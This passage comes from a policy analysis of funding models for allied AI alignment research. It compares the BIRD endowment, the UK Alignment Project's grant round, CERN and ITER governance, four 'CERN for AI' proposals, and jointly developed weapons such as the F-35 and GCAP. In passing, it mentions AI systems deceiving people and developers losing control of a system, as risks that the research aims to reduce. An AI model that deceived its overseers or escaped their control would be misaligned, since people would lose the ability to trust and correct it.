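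BIRD's repayment figures are better evidence, although they also come from the foundation. A company that reports a sale owes BIRD 5% of it, so it has no reason to exaggerate. BIRD counts $5.37 billion in direct sales so far, and 505 companies have made repayments, so many of the projects evidently led to products that sold.

Sales do not show what the companies would have done without a grant. General Electric told the evaluators that BIRD's grants let it do things it otherwise could not, but a company that hopes for another grant is likely to say so. A fairer test would compare proposals that narrowly won with those that narrowly lost. If the rejected applicants found other money and did just as well, the fund made little difference.

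### What an endowment protects

BIRD's income has been steady. Over the ten years to 2025, it earned about $85 million in interest and $15 million in repayments, and paid about $83 million in grants. It presumably spent much of the rest on running costs. Annual grants stayed between $6 million and just over $10 million through several changes of government in both countries.

The US–Israel Energy Center started more slowly. BIRD manages it, but the two governments fund it separately. The US Congress authorised it in 2014, with $4 million a year. Israel approved an equal amount in 2016, the energy departments signed an agreement in 2018, and the first three research groups began work in August and September 2020. If an alignment programme took six years to start, it would be studying very different models from the ones its founders had planned for.

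An endowment protects the money better than it protects the decisions. Officials from both governments sit on BIRD's board, and the governments can change the foundations' rules. In October 2020, they removed a ban on funding projects in territories that Israel has occupied since 1967. An endowment would not stop a government from appointing governors willing to keep an alignment fund away from a subject that embarrassed it.

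Inflation does more damage over time. American consumer prices have roughly tripled since 1984, so BIRD would need an endowment of about $330 million to match its buying power then. The Economic Strategy Institute found that the value of the foundations' grants fell by nearly a third between 1979 and about 2011. BSF had started accepting applications in each scientific field only every other year. Some Israeli researchers withdrew from BSF projects because European grants were larger and they could not hold both.

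BIRD adjusts the repayments it receives for inflation, but these made up only about 15% of its income over the past decade. Its general programme approved five projects in 2025, against an average of about 22 a year since 1977, though ten would be a fairer figure for 2025 because the board met only once that year while changing its schedule. The equal shares make the problem harder to fix, because if either government declines to add money, the other must either hold back too or give up the principle of equal payment.

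A fund can protect itself against inflation by reinvesting part of its income, but this leaves less money for grants at first. Suppose an endowment of £100 million earns 5% a year while prices rise by 3%. If the fund spends all £5 million of income each year, the real value of its grants will halve in about 23 years. If it instead reinvests £3 million in the first year, it can spend £2 million and increase that amount in line with prices, but its annual grants will take about 31 years to reach £5 million.

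A third option is to spend the capital as well as the returns, because the first decade probably matters much more for alignment than the fourth. At the same 5% return, £100 million would pay for grants of about £13 million a year for ten years and then run out. The governments would still have paid in advance, which is the main political advantage of an endowment, and the fund could spend two and a half times as much each year. If the field still needed the money in 2036, the partners could decide whether to continue.

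### The Alignment Project

AISI and its partners gathered contributions for a single round of grants, rather than creating an endowment, and added to them as more partners joined. The Canadian AI Safety Institute was the only foreign government body among the backers at the launch in July 2025. The other backers were two British public funders, UK Research and Innovation and ARIA; the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research; the companies Anthropic and Amazon Web Services; and three private funders, Schmidt Sciences, Halcyon Futures and the Safe AI Fund.

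The fund attracted more good proposals than it could afford. Irving (2025), then AISI's chief scientist, wrote in November that about 100 of the applications were very promising and that the fund was £13–17 million short. By February 2026 the partners had found another £12 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* lists the other new backers as Microsoft, Australia's AI Safety Institute and three private funders. OpenAI provided about a fifth of the £27 million total, so the fund was only partly an allied government programme.

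| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Applications | More than 800, from 466 institutions in 42 countries |
| Shortlisted for a full application | 101 |
| Funded | 60, in eight countries |

About one application in 13 succeeded. Winners came from eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, and applicants came from far more. The difference could reflect where the best alignment researchers work or which researchers the reviewers already knew.

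#### What the fund paid for

AISI described three of the projects in some detail. In one, LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is building a system called Scientist AI. One component proposes hypotheses and another checks them, and the two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. The developers also train the checker to pursue goals of its own as little as possible, so that it is less likely to deceive anyone. Bengio sits on the fund's advisory board. Conflicts of interest are probably common in such a small field, and AISI told applicants that it would consider them throughout the review.

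The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are applying the theory of incentives to AI. They ask, among other things, what an AI system should remember. Its designers can make it forget things, which no employer can do with a human worker, and this may offer new ways to shape its behaviour.

Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are studying optimisers, the procedures that adjust a model during training. Developers cannot easily predict which of many possible solutions today's optimisers will reach. The Stanford team's version follows a known probability distribution, which could make it easier to steer training towards a safe result. The team will also test whether a related change speeds up training and improves performance, so the project could advance AI capabilities as well as alignment.

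#### How the partners chose

Applicants first sent a short outline, which could include two statements of up to 500 words each and a budget note of up to 200. At that length, 800 outlines could have come to nearly a million words. AISI planned to close applications on 10 September 2025 and announce the shortlist a week later, a schedule few national research councils would attempt with that much to read.

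Each shortlisted team then worked with an AISI researcher for three or four weeks to improve its proposal. That researcher could not sit on the final panel, because helping a team might bias them toward its proposal. The panel required each project to be relevant, feasible, original and useful in practice, and its team to be capable of delivering it.

UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* also allowed each funder to review and score applications by its own criteria. In that respect, the fund resembles a virtual common pot. The rule probably helped recruit a mixed group of backers, since a venture investor and a government institute want different things. But a proposal that impressed the panel could still fail to interest any particular funder. The rule could also let an AI company avoid paying for research that might embarrass it.

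OpenAI gave up influence over which projects are selected. Its grant, which Renaissance Philanthropy helps to administer, pays for more of the projects that reviewers had already approved. This makes the grant more like a contribution to a shared fund.

#### The terms of a grant

Grants normally ranged from £50,000 to £1 million and covered all eligible costs. Teams could also get computing from Amazon and regular advice from AISI's researchers. For-profit applicants could receive venture capital in exchange for a stake in the company, whereas BIRD never asks for a stake.

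The fund was open to applicants of any nationality. It checked each organisation's legal registration and finances and looked for signs of fraud, but it did not require security clearances. These checks were sensible for open research, but a team that needed secret test questions would have had to get them some other way. The lead applicant had to have an employment contract with the host organisation for the whole project. Most doctoral students could therefore take part but not lead, and the fund sometimes matched independent researchers with a host.

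The first version of UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), from 30 July, recommended projects of four to six months, with longer ones possible case by case. Two weeks later, UK AISI explained that this applied only to projects it funded directly, and recommended six to 24 months for the fund in general. Annual government budgets may explain the difference, since other backers can more easily promise money for the following year. Six months is barely long enough to hire a researcher and run a serious experiment, so the partners' money may have been worth more to applicants than the same amount from AISI.

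Most recipients had to spend their own money first, because the fund paid monthly in arrears after they reported on their progress. A team with a one-year grant of £600,000 would need to cover about £50,000 of costs in the first month and wait for repayment. A large university can do that easily, but a new nonprofit may struggle. The fund would consider one advance payment for teams that needed it.

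Recipients own the intellectual property they produce. Under question 55 in the first version of the clarification document, the Alignment Project gets a free, worldwide, non-exclusive licence, which it can pass on to others. This is broader than the American government's licence under the Bayh-Dole Act, which cannot be transferred. The Project's licence should allow AISI to give a new monitoring method to the Canadian institute, or to a developer, without further permission from the university that invented it. However, the Alignment Project is a coalition, so each grant agreement needs to specify who holds the licence. If every backer holds it, Anthropic and OpenAI can use the findings for free. That would be good for safety but might put off a start-up that hoped to sell them a product based on the findings.

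#### The second round

In February 2026 AISI and the British government both announced that another round would open that summer. The round did not open, and a notice on the fund's website says, without giving a reason, that a similar programme is unlikely in 2026.

The departures to Resolution may have contributed to the change of plan. Irving was leaving, and *Reflections on AISI*, Irving's own account, gives family reasons. The person who had led the fund's strategy and operations also became a co-founder of Resolution, according to *Alex Holness-Tofts*, a profile by the research training programme MATS. But AISI has not linked the departures to the change, and a shortage of money or a shift in priorities could explain it equally well.

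The first round is too recent to judge by its results. A project that started in March 2026 and followed the general recommendation would finish between September 2026 and March 2028. AISI could then run the test that BIRD's evaluators did not, by comparing the work of the 60 winners with that of the 41 shortlisted teams that got no grant. The winners had better proposals on average, so the fairest comparison would be between teams close to the cut-off. AISI should ask the unsuccessful teams to take part soon, before it loses touch with them.

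### Comparing the two designs

| | BIRD's general programme | Alignment Project |
|---|---|---|
| Source of money | Endowment income and repayments | New contributions from governments, companies and private funders |
| Record | 1,086 projects since 1977 | 60 projects in one round |
| Applicants | An American and an Israeli company together | Organisations in any country, alone or together |
| Share of costs paid | Up to 50% | All eligible costs |
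| First payment | On signing | Usually after the first month's work |
| Intellectual property | No claim by the fund | Free licence for the fund |

BIRD offers better continuity. A researcher who misses one of its deadlines can apply at the next, while a team that spent the spring of 2026 preparing for the Alignment Project's second round had nowhere to send its proposal. This matters most for people deciding whether to enter the field, because a young mathematician is unlikely to change subjects for a grant that may not be renewed.

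The coalition raised £27 million (about $36 million) for immediate use, more than BIRD's general programme paid out in the previous four years. An endowment of that size earning 5% would have produced £1.35 million a year, enough for three average grants instead of 60. Repeating the first round every year from interest would require an endowment of £540 million.

The Alignment Project took less than seven months to go from launch to its public list of winners. BIRD was nearly as fast when it added a cybersecurity programme, which it announced in July 2022 and for which it chose the first projects in March 2023. The two governments funded that programme, rather than BIRD's endowment. Both funds had experienced staff when they started, which probably matters more for speed than the source of the money. Allies that want to move quickly could therefore add an alignment programme to an existing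 fund. Israel also has jointly financed industrial research funds with Canada, Singapore and South Korea, three countries that belong to the international network of AI institutes.

The Alignment Project is more open to applicants, but its rules on publication are less clear. AISI told applicants that any limits would depend on the funder and the type of project, and that they should check before releasing results. Google.org's conditions are stricter about openness, but a team can read them before it applies. Knowing the terms in advance is particularly important for an American university, because a single funder's right to forbid publication can remove the project's protection from export controls. A coalition could let each backer keep its own scoring criteria but require all of them to accept the same publication clause.

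## Shared laboratories on the model of CERN

A fund like the Alignment Project pays researchers to work where they already are. When research needs equipment that no single government wants to pay for, governments sometimes build a shared laboratory. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, is the best-known example, and people who want a similar laboratory for AI often call it a "CERN for AI". Few of them would copy CERN's rules, though those rules help explain why CERN has worked for 70 years.

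### CERN's founding rules

CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953) gives control to a council in which each member state has one vote. Germany pays about a fifth of the budget but has the same vote as Estonia. The council decides ordinary matters by simple majority. It needs two-thirds of the members voting to adopt a budget, and two-thirds of all the members to appoint a director-general.

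Each country's contribution depends on its national income, averaged over the latest three years. The Council can cap the largest shares and reduce the bill for poorer members. A country that joins late also pays towards the machines the others have already built. National income is a crude measure of a country's interest in particle physics, but a government can't easily understate it to pay less.

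The director-general is CERN's chief executive, who prepares the budget, recommends whom to hire and attends Council meetings without a vote. Neither the director-general nor the staff may take instructions from any government, including their own, and the member states promise not to try to influence them.

Article II of the CERN Convention limits the laboratory to research "of a pure scientific and fundamental character", bars work for military requirements, and requires it to publish its results or otherwise make them generally available.

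These rules depend on one another. Each member has one vote, so in a council of 25, 17 small countries could pass a budget that the other eight mostly pay for. The large countries can tolerate this because the majority decides only how to spend the money and cannot keep the results from anyone. If the Council also decided who could see a dangerous finding, Germany would probably want more than one vote. The income formula and the duty to publish also leave governments with less to bargain over, which makes it easier for them to let a director-general run the laboratory.

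CERN needs few secrecy rules because it publishes its results. Staff don't need clearances to read them, and export controls mostly exempt published science. Members must help scientists and information to move between countries, but under Article III of CERN's convention, a member may withhold information if it thinks sharing it would harm its security. Physicists rarely need such information, and the Higgs boson has no known military use. Politics can still disrupt cooperation, as in 2024, when CERN ended its agreements with Russia and Belarus over the war in Ukraine, although their scientists had worked on nothing secret there.

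An alignment laboratory could adopt Article II of the CERN convention unchanged if it worked on theorems, or on models whose weights anyone can download. It would have difficulty meeting the article's requirement to publish results if it studied a company's unreleased model, because the company would insist on keeping some details confidential. The article's exclusion of military work would also prevent the laboratory from testing a model for an air force.

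### ITER and fair return

ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in southern France, is a less encouraging model. It is meant to show that fusion, which releases energy by joining light atomic nuclei, can produce much more heat than it takes to keep the fuel hot. Its members are the European Union, China, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States. The EU pays about 45% of the construction cost, and each of the others pays about 9%.

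The members provide roughly 90% of this, by value, as components. Each has a domestic agency that orders parts from its own industry and ships them to France, where a central organisation assembles the reactor. For instance, Europe and South Korea divided the nine sections of the vacuum vessel, the steel chamber that will hold the hot fuel.

ITER has a strong form of fair return, the rule that each country gets back contracts in proportion to what it paid. Its members spend most of their money at home, so they hardly need to track contracts. The European Space Agency applies the rule to cash by tracking the ratio between the contracts a country's firms have won and the share its payments would justify. CERN has a much weaker version. It generally buys from the lowest bidder, but a firm from a country that has received less than its share may match the lowest price if its own bid was close.

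Fair return makes the spending easier for a government to defend and spreads skills, but it also costs more. Suppose a factory for vessel sections costs €100 million to set up and each section then costs €50 million. One factory could make all nine for €550 million. Two factories would need €650 million, 18% more, and engineers would have to make sure sections from different factories fitted together.

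Under ITER's annex on intellectual property, a member generally owns what its own agency and contractors invent, but must license it free of charge to the other members for publicly funded fusion research. For commercial fusion, members can charge each other, on terms no worse than they offer anyone else. Those rules suit a technology that will take decades to reach the market. But the most important users of alignment methods are companies that already sell products, such as OpenAI and Google, and a licence that was free only for public research would not cover them.

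#### The delays

When the members signed the ITER agreement in 2006, they expected to build the reactor for about €5 billion and switch it on in 2016. A new plan in 2016 moved the start to 2025. Under the plan ITER's managers presented in 2024, research will start in 2034, with a more complete machine than earlier plans envisaged, and the reactor will begin using its full fuel mixture in 2039. The managers asked for about €5 billion more, on top of an estimate that had already passed €20 billion. Nobody knows the exact total, because each member pays for its own components and doesn't have to tell the others what they cost. The US Department of Energy once estimated $65 billion, which ITER disputed.

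An outside review in 2013, led by William Madia, a former director of two American national laboratories, put much of the blame on management. It found too many senior managers, slow decisions, a schedule nobody believed and a poor relationship between the central organisation and the seven domestic agencies. It recommended replacing the director-general sooner than planned. The agencies answered to their own governments, so the director-general was responsible for finishing the reactor but could not give orders to the people making most of it. A change to one component could also raise the cost of another member's component, and the central organisation had little money to compensate anyone. Members agreed to give the director-general more authority before Bernard Bigot took the job in 2015. They also created a reserve fund for design changes.

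Those reforms helped, but the project still fell behind schedule. ITER's managers later blamed the pandemic and manufacturing faults, including cracked cooling pipes and vessel sections with the wrong dimensions. The French nuclear regulator also held up assembly. Some of these delays would probably have happened under any management, because nobody had built such a machine before.

In-kind contributions can work. Universities in dozens of countries built parts of the huge detectors at the Large Hadron Collider, CERN's main accelerator, and the parts worked. But CERN built most of the accelerator itself, with its own budget and engineers, and the accelerator still opened about three years late.

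A shared AI laboratory would face a milder version of ITER's problem with in-kind contributions. Computing time is easier to contribute than a magnet, since the same program can often run in Finland or Italy. But training a large model usually works best on many chips in one place, so five smaller national computers could be worth much less to the laboratory than their price suggests.

### Four proposals with the same name

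#### A laboratory for safety research

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart, Trager and colleagues, 2023) outlines an "AI Safety Project", the proposal closest to joint alignment research. The project would bring together leading researchers and give them plenty of computing power, engineering help and models to study, which companies would agree to provide. Membership could be broad, because the aim is to produce safety methods for everyone. The laboratory could publish most of its work while keeping the companies' models and any hazardous findings secret.

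The project would not need to train the most advanced models itself, which makes it by far the cheapest of the four. It would instead depend on companies for access to their models, and a company could withdraw its model from a study that might embarrass it. Ho and colleagues recognise that the project might draw safety researchers away from the companies, where they are closest to the newest systems. Joint appointments could reduce that loss, although a researcher who was still paid by a company would be less independent.

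#### A European laboratory that builds models

*Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025), published by the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, is the most detailed plan. It proposes a European institution that would study interpretability and reliability, train advanced general-purpose models, develop applications and work on hardware. The founding members would be countries in the EU and the wider European Economic Area, plus the UK, Switzerland and Canada.

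The plan has two security tiers. In the lower tier, a programme director would coordinate teams at universities and companies around Europe. The upper tier would handle findings with dangerous uses. In-house teams in secure buildings would do nearly all of its work, with very little outside collaboration. Each programme would spend its first three months refining its plan under review by independent experts, and the leadership would then assign the programme to a tier. Only full members could join upper-tier work, though partial members would pay much less.

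The institution would also release its models according to risk. It would publish the weights of the safest models, license the weights of riskier ones to approved companies in exchange for programme funding, and keep the most dangerous on its own computers, where customers could use them only as a service. A company that helped fund a programme could receive part of the intellectual property.

The proposal keeps CERN's strong director but changes most of the other rules. Votes could depend partly on how much each country invests, and major decisions would need a weighted supermajority. This makes sense because the board would approve the release of powerful models, so its votes would matter far more than votes at CERN. The board would consist of national political representatives, because Petropoulos and colleagues think governments would otherwise seek influence informally. They want to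 keep those representatives out of daily decisions, and warn that countries with too much say over programmes might favour their own industries. Their plan still makes one concession to fair return by spreading the lower tier's work and computing centres across several countries.

The blueprint estimates the cost at €30–35 billion over the first three years, including about €25 billion for data centres. CERN has used its main tunnel since 1989, but the blueprint puts the average life of an AI chip at four years. If chips accounted for €15 billion of the initial cost, replacing them every four years would cost nearly €4 billion a year, more than twice CERN's annual budget.

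The blueprint therefore calls for long-term commitments and cites CERN, describing its members as having committed for at least seven years. This misreads the treaty, because under Article XII the seven years ran from the date CERN's Convention came into force and ended in 1961. A member that gave notice in March 2027 could normally leave at the end of 2028. CERN's members presumably stay today because they want to.

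Petropoulos and colleagues would set up the institution as a Joint Undertaking, a type of public-private body under EU law, because they think a treaty would take too long. EuroHPC, the Joint Undertaking that runs Europe's shared supercomputers, started work ten months after it was proposed. CERN's founders took about two years and seven months to go from their first agreement, in February 1952, to a treaty in force, but the first agreement created a temporary council that planned the laboratory in the meantime. Allies who wanted a treaty for alignment research could also start with an agreement that creates a temporary planning council.

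#### An allied programme led by the United States

In the third version, the United States and its allies would join with companies to train the most advanced models. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, presents this as one of four institutions, alongside national regulation, an international inspection agency and an agreement to sell advanced chips only to countries that accept inspection. The programme would begin with a pilot, grow if it went well and gradually take in other projects. Training would move to a few heavily guarded sites.

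Belfield argues that the programme could be safer, more secure and more legitimate than projects run by large companies or by one government. The strongest incentive to join would be access to scarce chips. Allies would get a say in systems that American companies now control, and the US government would get money and wider support. The contract would determine who owned the models, and it would be hard to write because the companies would bring their own models and training methods as background IP. The weights and many of the training methods would almost certainly be secret.

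Allies would also have to trust Washington not to change the terms. It briefly changed them in September, when it asked companies to keep new models from AISI. An ally would want a binding agreement on access before it paid for a data centre in Texas.

#### A closed international monopoly

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) went furthest in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, proposing a consortium that would be the only institution in the world permitted to develop advanced AI. Its member states would ban everyone else from developing it and would share the benefits fairly among themselves. Companies could still build narrow systems, such as a program that reads medical scans. The consortium would be highly secure, so outsiders would see little of its work on advanced models.

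The laboratory's work would be secret, unlike CERN's. If a single badly designed system could cause a catastrophe anywhere, publishing instructions for building one would defeat the purpose of the ban. The proposal deliberately leaves aside the hardest questions, which are whether governments could agree on such a ban and how they would enforce it. The members would also have to trust whoever ran the only laboratory, since no competitor could expose its mistakes.

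| Proposal | Who joins | Who owns the results | What is secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety laboratory | Potentially many governments, with companies lending models | Probably nobody exclusively, if the laboratory publishes its methods | Companies' models and hazardous findings |
| European laboratory | EU and EEA countries, the UK, Switzerland and Canada | The institution, with part of the rights for some companies that pay | Upper-tier research and the weights of riskier models |
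| US-led programme | The United States, allies and companies | Depends on the contract between them | Weights and many training methods |
| International monopoly | Any state that signs and enforces the ban | Members share the benefits | Nearly all work on advanced AI |

### Objections and replies

CERN avoids secrets partly by avoiding military work, but an AI laboratory can't do the same just by excluding military work in its charter, because a model that finds software flaws for people who want to repair them will also find them for an attacker. The European blueprint would sort programmes by risk and keep the dangerous ones in-house. This is sensible when the danger is obvious from the start, but it works less well when a lower-tier programme involves a dozen universities and one of them discovers that a method for making models more honest also makes them much better at hacking. Moving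 the programme to the upper tier at that point would protect later findings, but people at the other eleven universities might already know enough to reproduce the first one.

A laboratory that trains advanced models also adds a competitor to the race. Petropoulos and colleagues welcome this because they think the world needs several centres of innovation if AI is to reflect democratic values. Hausenloy and colleagues want only one developer, because each additional developer could lose control of a system. People who worry mainly about a few American companies having too much power will find the European plan attractive. Those more worried about accidents should prefer either the safety laboratory, which adds no competitor, or the single developer.

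Critics also doubt that governments could catch up with companies that already have the chips and the people. The blueprint mentions that Microsoft planned to spend $80 billion on infrastructure in one year. It argues, however, that the richest developer need not win, because DeepSeek, a Chinese company with relatively modest resources, had built competitive models. Anthropic's recent account of its own training partly supports this argument, attributing much of the progress to better methods. But the companies' employees know most of those methods, and a shared laboratory would have to hire them.

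The same evidence weakens the case for the American-led programme. Belfield assumes that developers will keep making progress mainly by using more computing power, so only the richest companies and states would soon be able to afford the most advanced training. Belfield concedes that significant improvements in algorithms would make the paper's four institutions much less attractive. The argument still has some force because chips matter a great deal, but a country with fewer chips and good ideas now has less reason to join.

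Hiring may be the harder problem to solve. EuroHPC, the blueprint's legal model, had only 36 staff at the end of 2023, well short of its target, which it blamed on a small administrative team and a shortage of rare specialists. The blueprint would allow much higher salaries than EuroHPC's rules do. It also praises AISI as a start-up within government that hired good people quickly. But some of AISI's senior staff have since left to found Resolution, which suggests that a public laboratory may find it harder to keep such people than to attract them.

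The last objection is that a laboratory would distract governments from enforcing rules. Ministers like visible projects such as new buildings, and a government with its own AI developer might hesitate to regulate developers strictly. Belfield proposes building the laboratory alongside regulation and giving chips only to those who comply. Hausenloy and colleagues consider the ban on other developers as important as the laboratory. The European blueprint would have the institution follow a public safety framework, with independent audits, in the hope that companies would copy it. This is the weakest of the three replies, because companies that are ahead have little reason to copy a slower competitor. There is a better reply for a safety laboratory, which could supply the working tests that regulators need and few of them can develop themselves.

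### What governments have funded

European governments have started to fund something like the second proposal, on a much smaller scale. On 2 December 2026, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) with the European Commission. According to the French president's office (Élysée, *L'Europe lance EFAI*, 2026), the partners will combine public computing capacity and private investment to create a research laboratory. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports initial funding of more than €1 billion and a planned start in the second quarter of 2027.

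Private partners have committed €800 million over five years to the non-profit project, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* (2026). If that is part of the €1 billion, they are providing most of the money, and the governments' main contribution may be computing time. The full €1 billion is about a thirtieth of what the Centre for Future Generations thought a European laboratory would need for its first three years. Britain, Switzerland and Canada, which the think tank wanted as founders, are not among the seven countries.

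EFAI is a capability project, meant to build advanced models and make Europe less dependent on American and Chinese ones. But if it trained a strong model, alignment researchers might be able to study the weights, training data and earlier versions, which American companies guard closely, without needing permission from the US government. The private backers will probably want some control over those assets, so researchers should ask for access while the partners are still writing the rules.

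Other European programmes pay for equipment without creating a shared laboratory. In October 2026 the Commission launched RAISE, through which Nvidia, Mistral, Google DeepMind and others have pledged resources to scientists who use AI. Contributions can include models, computing capacity, data and training, according to The Brussels Times' *EU initiative pushes AI tools for science but demands ethical research* (2026). The EU is also choosing groups to build "AI gigafactories", very large computing centres that would each need at least €4–5 billion of investment. Its tender calls for a "predominantly industrial, market-driven model", as Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) reports, so an alignment team would probably be one customer among many.

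No government appears to have funded the American-led programme or the international monopoly. Allies have not built a shared laboratory for safety research either, although it would cost the least of the three and they already have much of what it needs. AISI has the staff and some access to models, and EuroHPC has the computers.

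## Weapons developed jointly by allies

Allied governments have spent far more developing weapons together than on shared laboratories. Companies do most of the work, much of it is secret, and each partner wants to know whether it may modify the finished product or pass it on. Partners in an alignment programme would have to settle the same issues.

### The F-35 and what a contribution buys

The F-35 is a stealth fighter that the American company Lockheed Martin builds for the United States and its allies. Some allies only buy it, while others became partners by helping to pay for its development at one of three levels. Britain, the only partner at the top level, committed $2 billion in 2001. Italy paid about $1 billion and the Netherlands about $800 million to join the second level. Canada, Australia, Norway, Denmark and Turkey each paid less than $200 million to join the third.

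According to the National Audit Office's *The UK's F-35 capability* (2025), Britain's funding gave it 25% of the votes on design decisions during the main development phase, although it is buying under 5% of the aircraft. But the United States has placed about 80% of the orders and runs the programme office, where partners need informal influence as well as formal procedures to get changes made. Britain has 38 staff there, more than any other partner, but does not expect full use of its Meteor missile on the F-35 until the early 2030s. It had wanted this by December 2024, and the delay is partly due to the low priority the programme gave the missile.

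The programme awards contracts by competition and does not guarantee any country a fair return. British companies make at least 15% of each aircraft by value and have won about £22 billion of contracts, twice what the British government has spent. The auditors present this as a two-to-one benefit, but this overstates the benefit because the companies had to pay for staff and materials out of the £22 billion. Still, the British contracts show that a country with good suppliers may not need a guaranteed share.

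Partners in the F-35 programme divide later development costs according to how many aircraft each plans to buy. Britain plans to buy 138 aircraft out of an original total of 3,088, so its share was 4.47%. In 2019 the United States expelled Turkey from the programme for buying a Russian air-defence system, even though Turkish companies had been making more than 900 parts for the F-35. Turkey's 100 planned aircraft dropped out of the total, and Britain's share rose to 4.62%.

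#### The dispute over software

The United States agreed in 2001 that Britain could decide where and how to use its F-35 fighters. This did not make Britain fully independent, because a country that cannot change a fighter's software needs someone else's help to add a missile or correct a fault. In March 2006 Lord Drayson, the British procurement minister, told American senators that Britain could not buy the F-35 without the technical information to operate it independently. The two governments settled the dispute that year and set out Britain's requirements in an annex to the programme's main agreement.

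Britain did not get independent access to the source code. In 2009 an American programme official said that no partner would have it. Britain shares a laboratory with allies at an American air base in Florida, where they prepare the files the aircraft uses to recognise threats. Britain can therefore update much of the aircraft's information but cannot rewrite the program that uses it.

To use the freedom it had negotiated, Britain also had to pay for buildings and staff. It has built four of the five facilities it needs. In 2021 it postponed the fifth, for checking that the aircraft remain stealthy, to save £82 million by 2025. The auditors later concluded that the delay would add £16 million to the total cost by 2031–32.

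The aircraft is much better than its predecessors, but it has been late and expensive. In 2023, 91% of the aircraft and all of the engines arrived late. By then, the programme's development and purchase costs were $47 billion above the 2012 forecast.

### The SM-3 Block IIA and work divided by component

The United States and Japan developed the SM-3 Block IIA, a ship-launched missile that destroys ballistic missiles in space. They began joint research in 1999, a year after North Korea fired a rocket over Japan, and agreed in 2006 to develop the missile together. Early plans put the cost at $2.1–2.7 billion, with Japan paying $1–1.2 billion and the United States the rest.

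The partners divided the missile into parts. Mitsubishi Heavy Industries led the Japanese work on the nose cone, the second- and third-stage rocket motors and the steering section. The American company Raytheon was responsible for the warhead, which hits the target directly, and for assembling the missile. Once the partners had agreed on dimensions, connections and signals, each team could design its part largely on its own, so Japan could build the motors without knowing everything about the warhead.

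The missile first hit a target in February 2017, about two years after the partners had planned to finish development. Two of the next tests failed, one because of a crew member's mistake and the other because the third-stage motor did not ignite. Because the missile had separate parts, engineers could trace the motor failure to one component and correct it without redesigning the rest. In 2020 the missile destroyed a target with the range of an intercontinental missile, a task it was not originally meant to perform.

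Japan had long banned most arms exports, so it made an exception for the project. The United States needed Japanese consent to pass the missile to anyone else, and it wanted to station some in Europe. In June 2011 Japan agreed to allow such transfers if they supported its own security or international peace, and if the recipient had adequate rules against passing the missile on. Japan could still refuse, but the Americans now knew what conditions a request had to meet. Alignment partners could set similar conditions for sharing a finding, preferably at the start rather than five years in.

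### The Global Combat Air Programme and a single customer

Britain, Italy and Japan are developing a fighter through the Global Combat Air Programme (GCAP) and want it in service by 2035. They designed the programme to avoid the mistakes of the Eurofighter Typhoon, which Britain and Italy built with Germany and Spain. Brian Phillipson, a former head of the Eurofighter company, described the main mistake in evidence for the House of Commons Defence Committee's report *The Global Combat Air Programme* (2025). Industry was nominally responsible for some decisions, but all four governments had to ratify them separately, so officials in one country could hold up a decision over an unrelated issue.

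The Global Combat Air Programme (GCAP), through which Britain, Italy and Japan are developing a fighter aircraft, has one customer and one main supplier. Under the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Convention on the Establishment of the 'Global Combat Air Programme'* (2024), the customer is an agency that negotiates and signs the contracts, supervised by a steering committee with equal numbers of representatives from each country. The main supplier is Edgewing, which BAE Systems, Leonardo and a Japanese company own in equal shares. New members and changes to the treaty need unanimous consent. The governments left the committee's other decision rules to a separate arrangement, so an outsider can't tell how often one country can block the other two.

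The British government replied to the House of Commons Defence Committee that joint teams would develop joint IP, and that this would support each country's "Freedom of Modification". Britain seems to have learned from the F-35, since it is asking for the right to modify the new aircraft as well as fly it. The companies still bring background IP from earlier aircraft, and the public documents do not explain what happens to it.

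The treaty has been less useful for getting money on time. It obliges the three countries to contribute but does not fix the amounts. Britain delayed its defence spending plan in 2026, so the partners needed a £686 million stopgap contract to keep the companies working. Japan's prime minister reportedly threatened to cancel a visit to Britain (Kington, 2026, *Multibillion-dollar contract secures ‘major step forward’ for GCAP fighter jet*). On the day the stopgap expired, Britain committed £8.6 billion over four years, and the agency signed a £4.6 billion contract with Edgewing three days later. In October, Edgewing opened the first of its three planned engineering sites (West, 2026, *Edgewing opens first GCAP engineering site in Turin*). Nobody will know for years whether the partners can meet the 2035 date.

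Leaving is deliberately hard. A country that wants to withdraw must consult the others and then give 12 months' notice, and it must still meet its outstanding obligations on costs and secrets after it leaves. Trevor Taylor of RUSI said in the International Relations and Defence Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2024) that partners in such projects usually also sign a classified memorandum, which can require a departing country to help the others continue. Britain paid tens of millions of pounds to leave the earlier Boxer armoured vehicle project.

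#### Rules on exports

The three GCAP partners want to sell their fighter abroad because a longer production run makes each aircraft cheaper. Germany, a partner in the Typhoon fighter, blocked a British sale of 48 of those aircraft to Saudi Arabia for years over human rights, and relented only in early 2024. Under article 50 of the GCAP treaty, each country must support a partner's proposed export "to the maximum extent possible", subject to its own laws and security interests. If one country has concerns, all three must begin high-level talks without delay.

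A member of the House of Lords suggested to Taylor that everyone therefore had a veto. Taylor saw a "nuanced change", because the countries had agreed to decide collectively. Both have a point. Britain probably couldn't deliver an aircraft if Japan refused to license the Japanese parts, but the treaty creates an expectation that Japan will agree, and Japan would have to explain a refusal at a high level. Japan has already relaxed its rules to allow GCAP exports to 15 countries.

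### The Future Combat Air System and the fight over leadership

France and Germany began planning the Future Combat Air System (FCAS) in 2017, and Spain joined later. The main part was a new fighter that would fly with drones and share data with them from about 2040. The programme was expected to cost $115bn (Singsit, 2026, *Germany, France abandon $115bn new-generation fighter jet programme*). The French company Dassault led the work on the fighter, while Airbus represented Germany and Spain.

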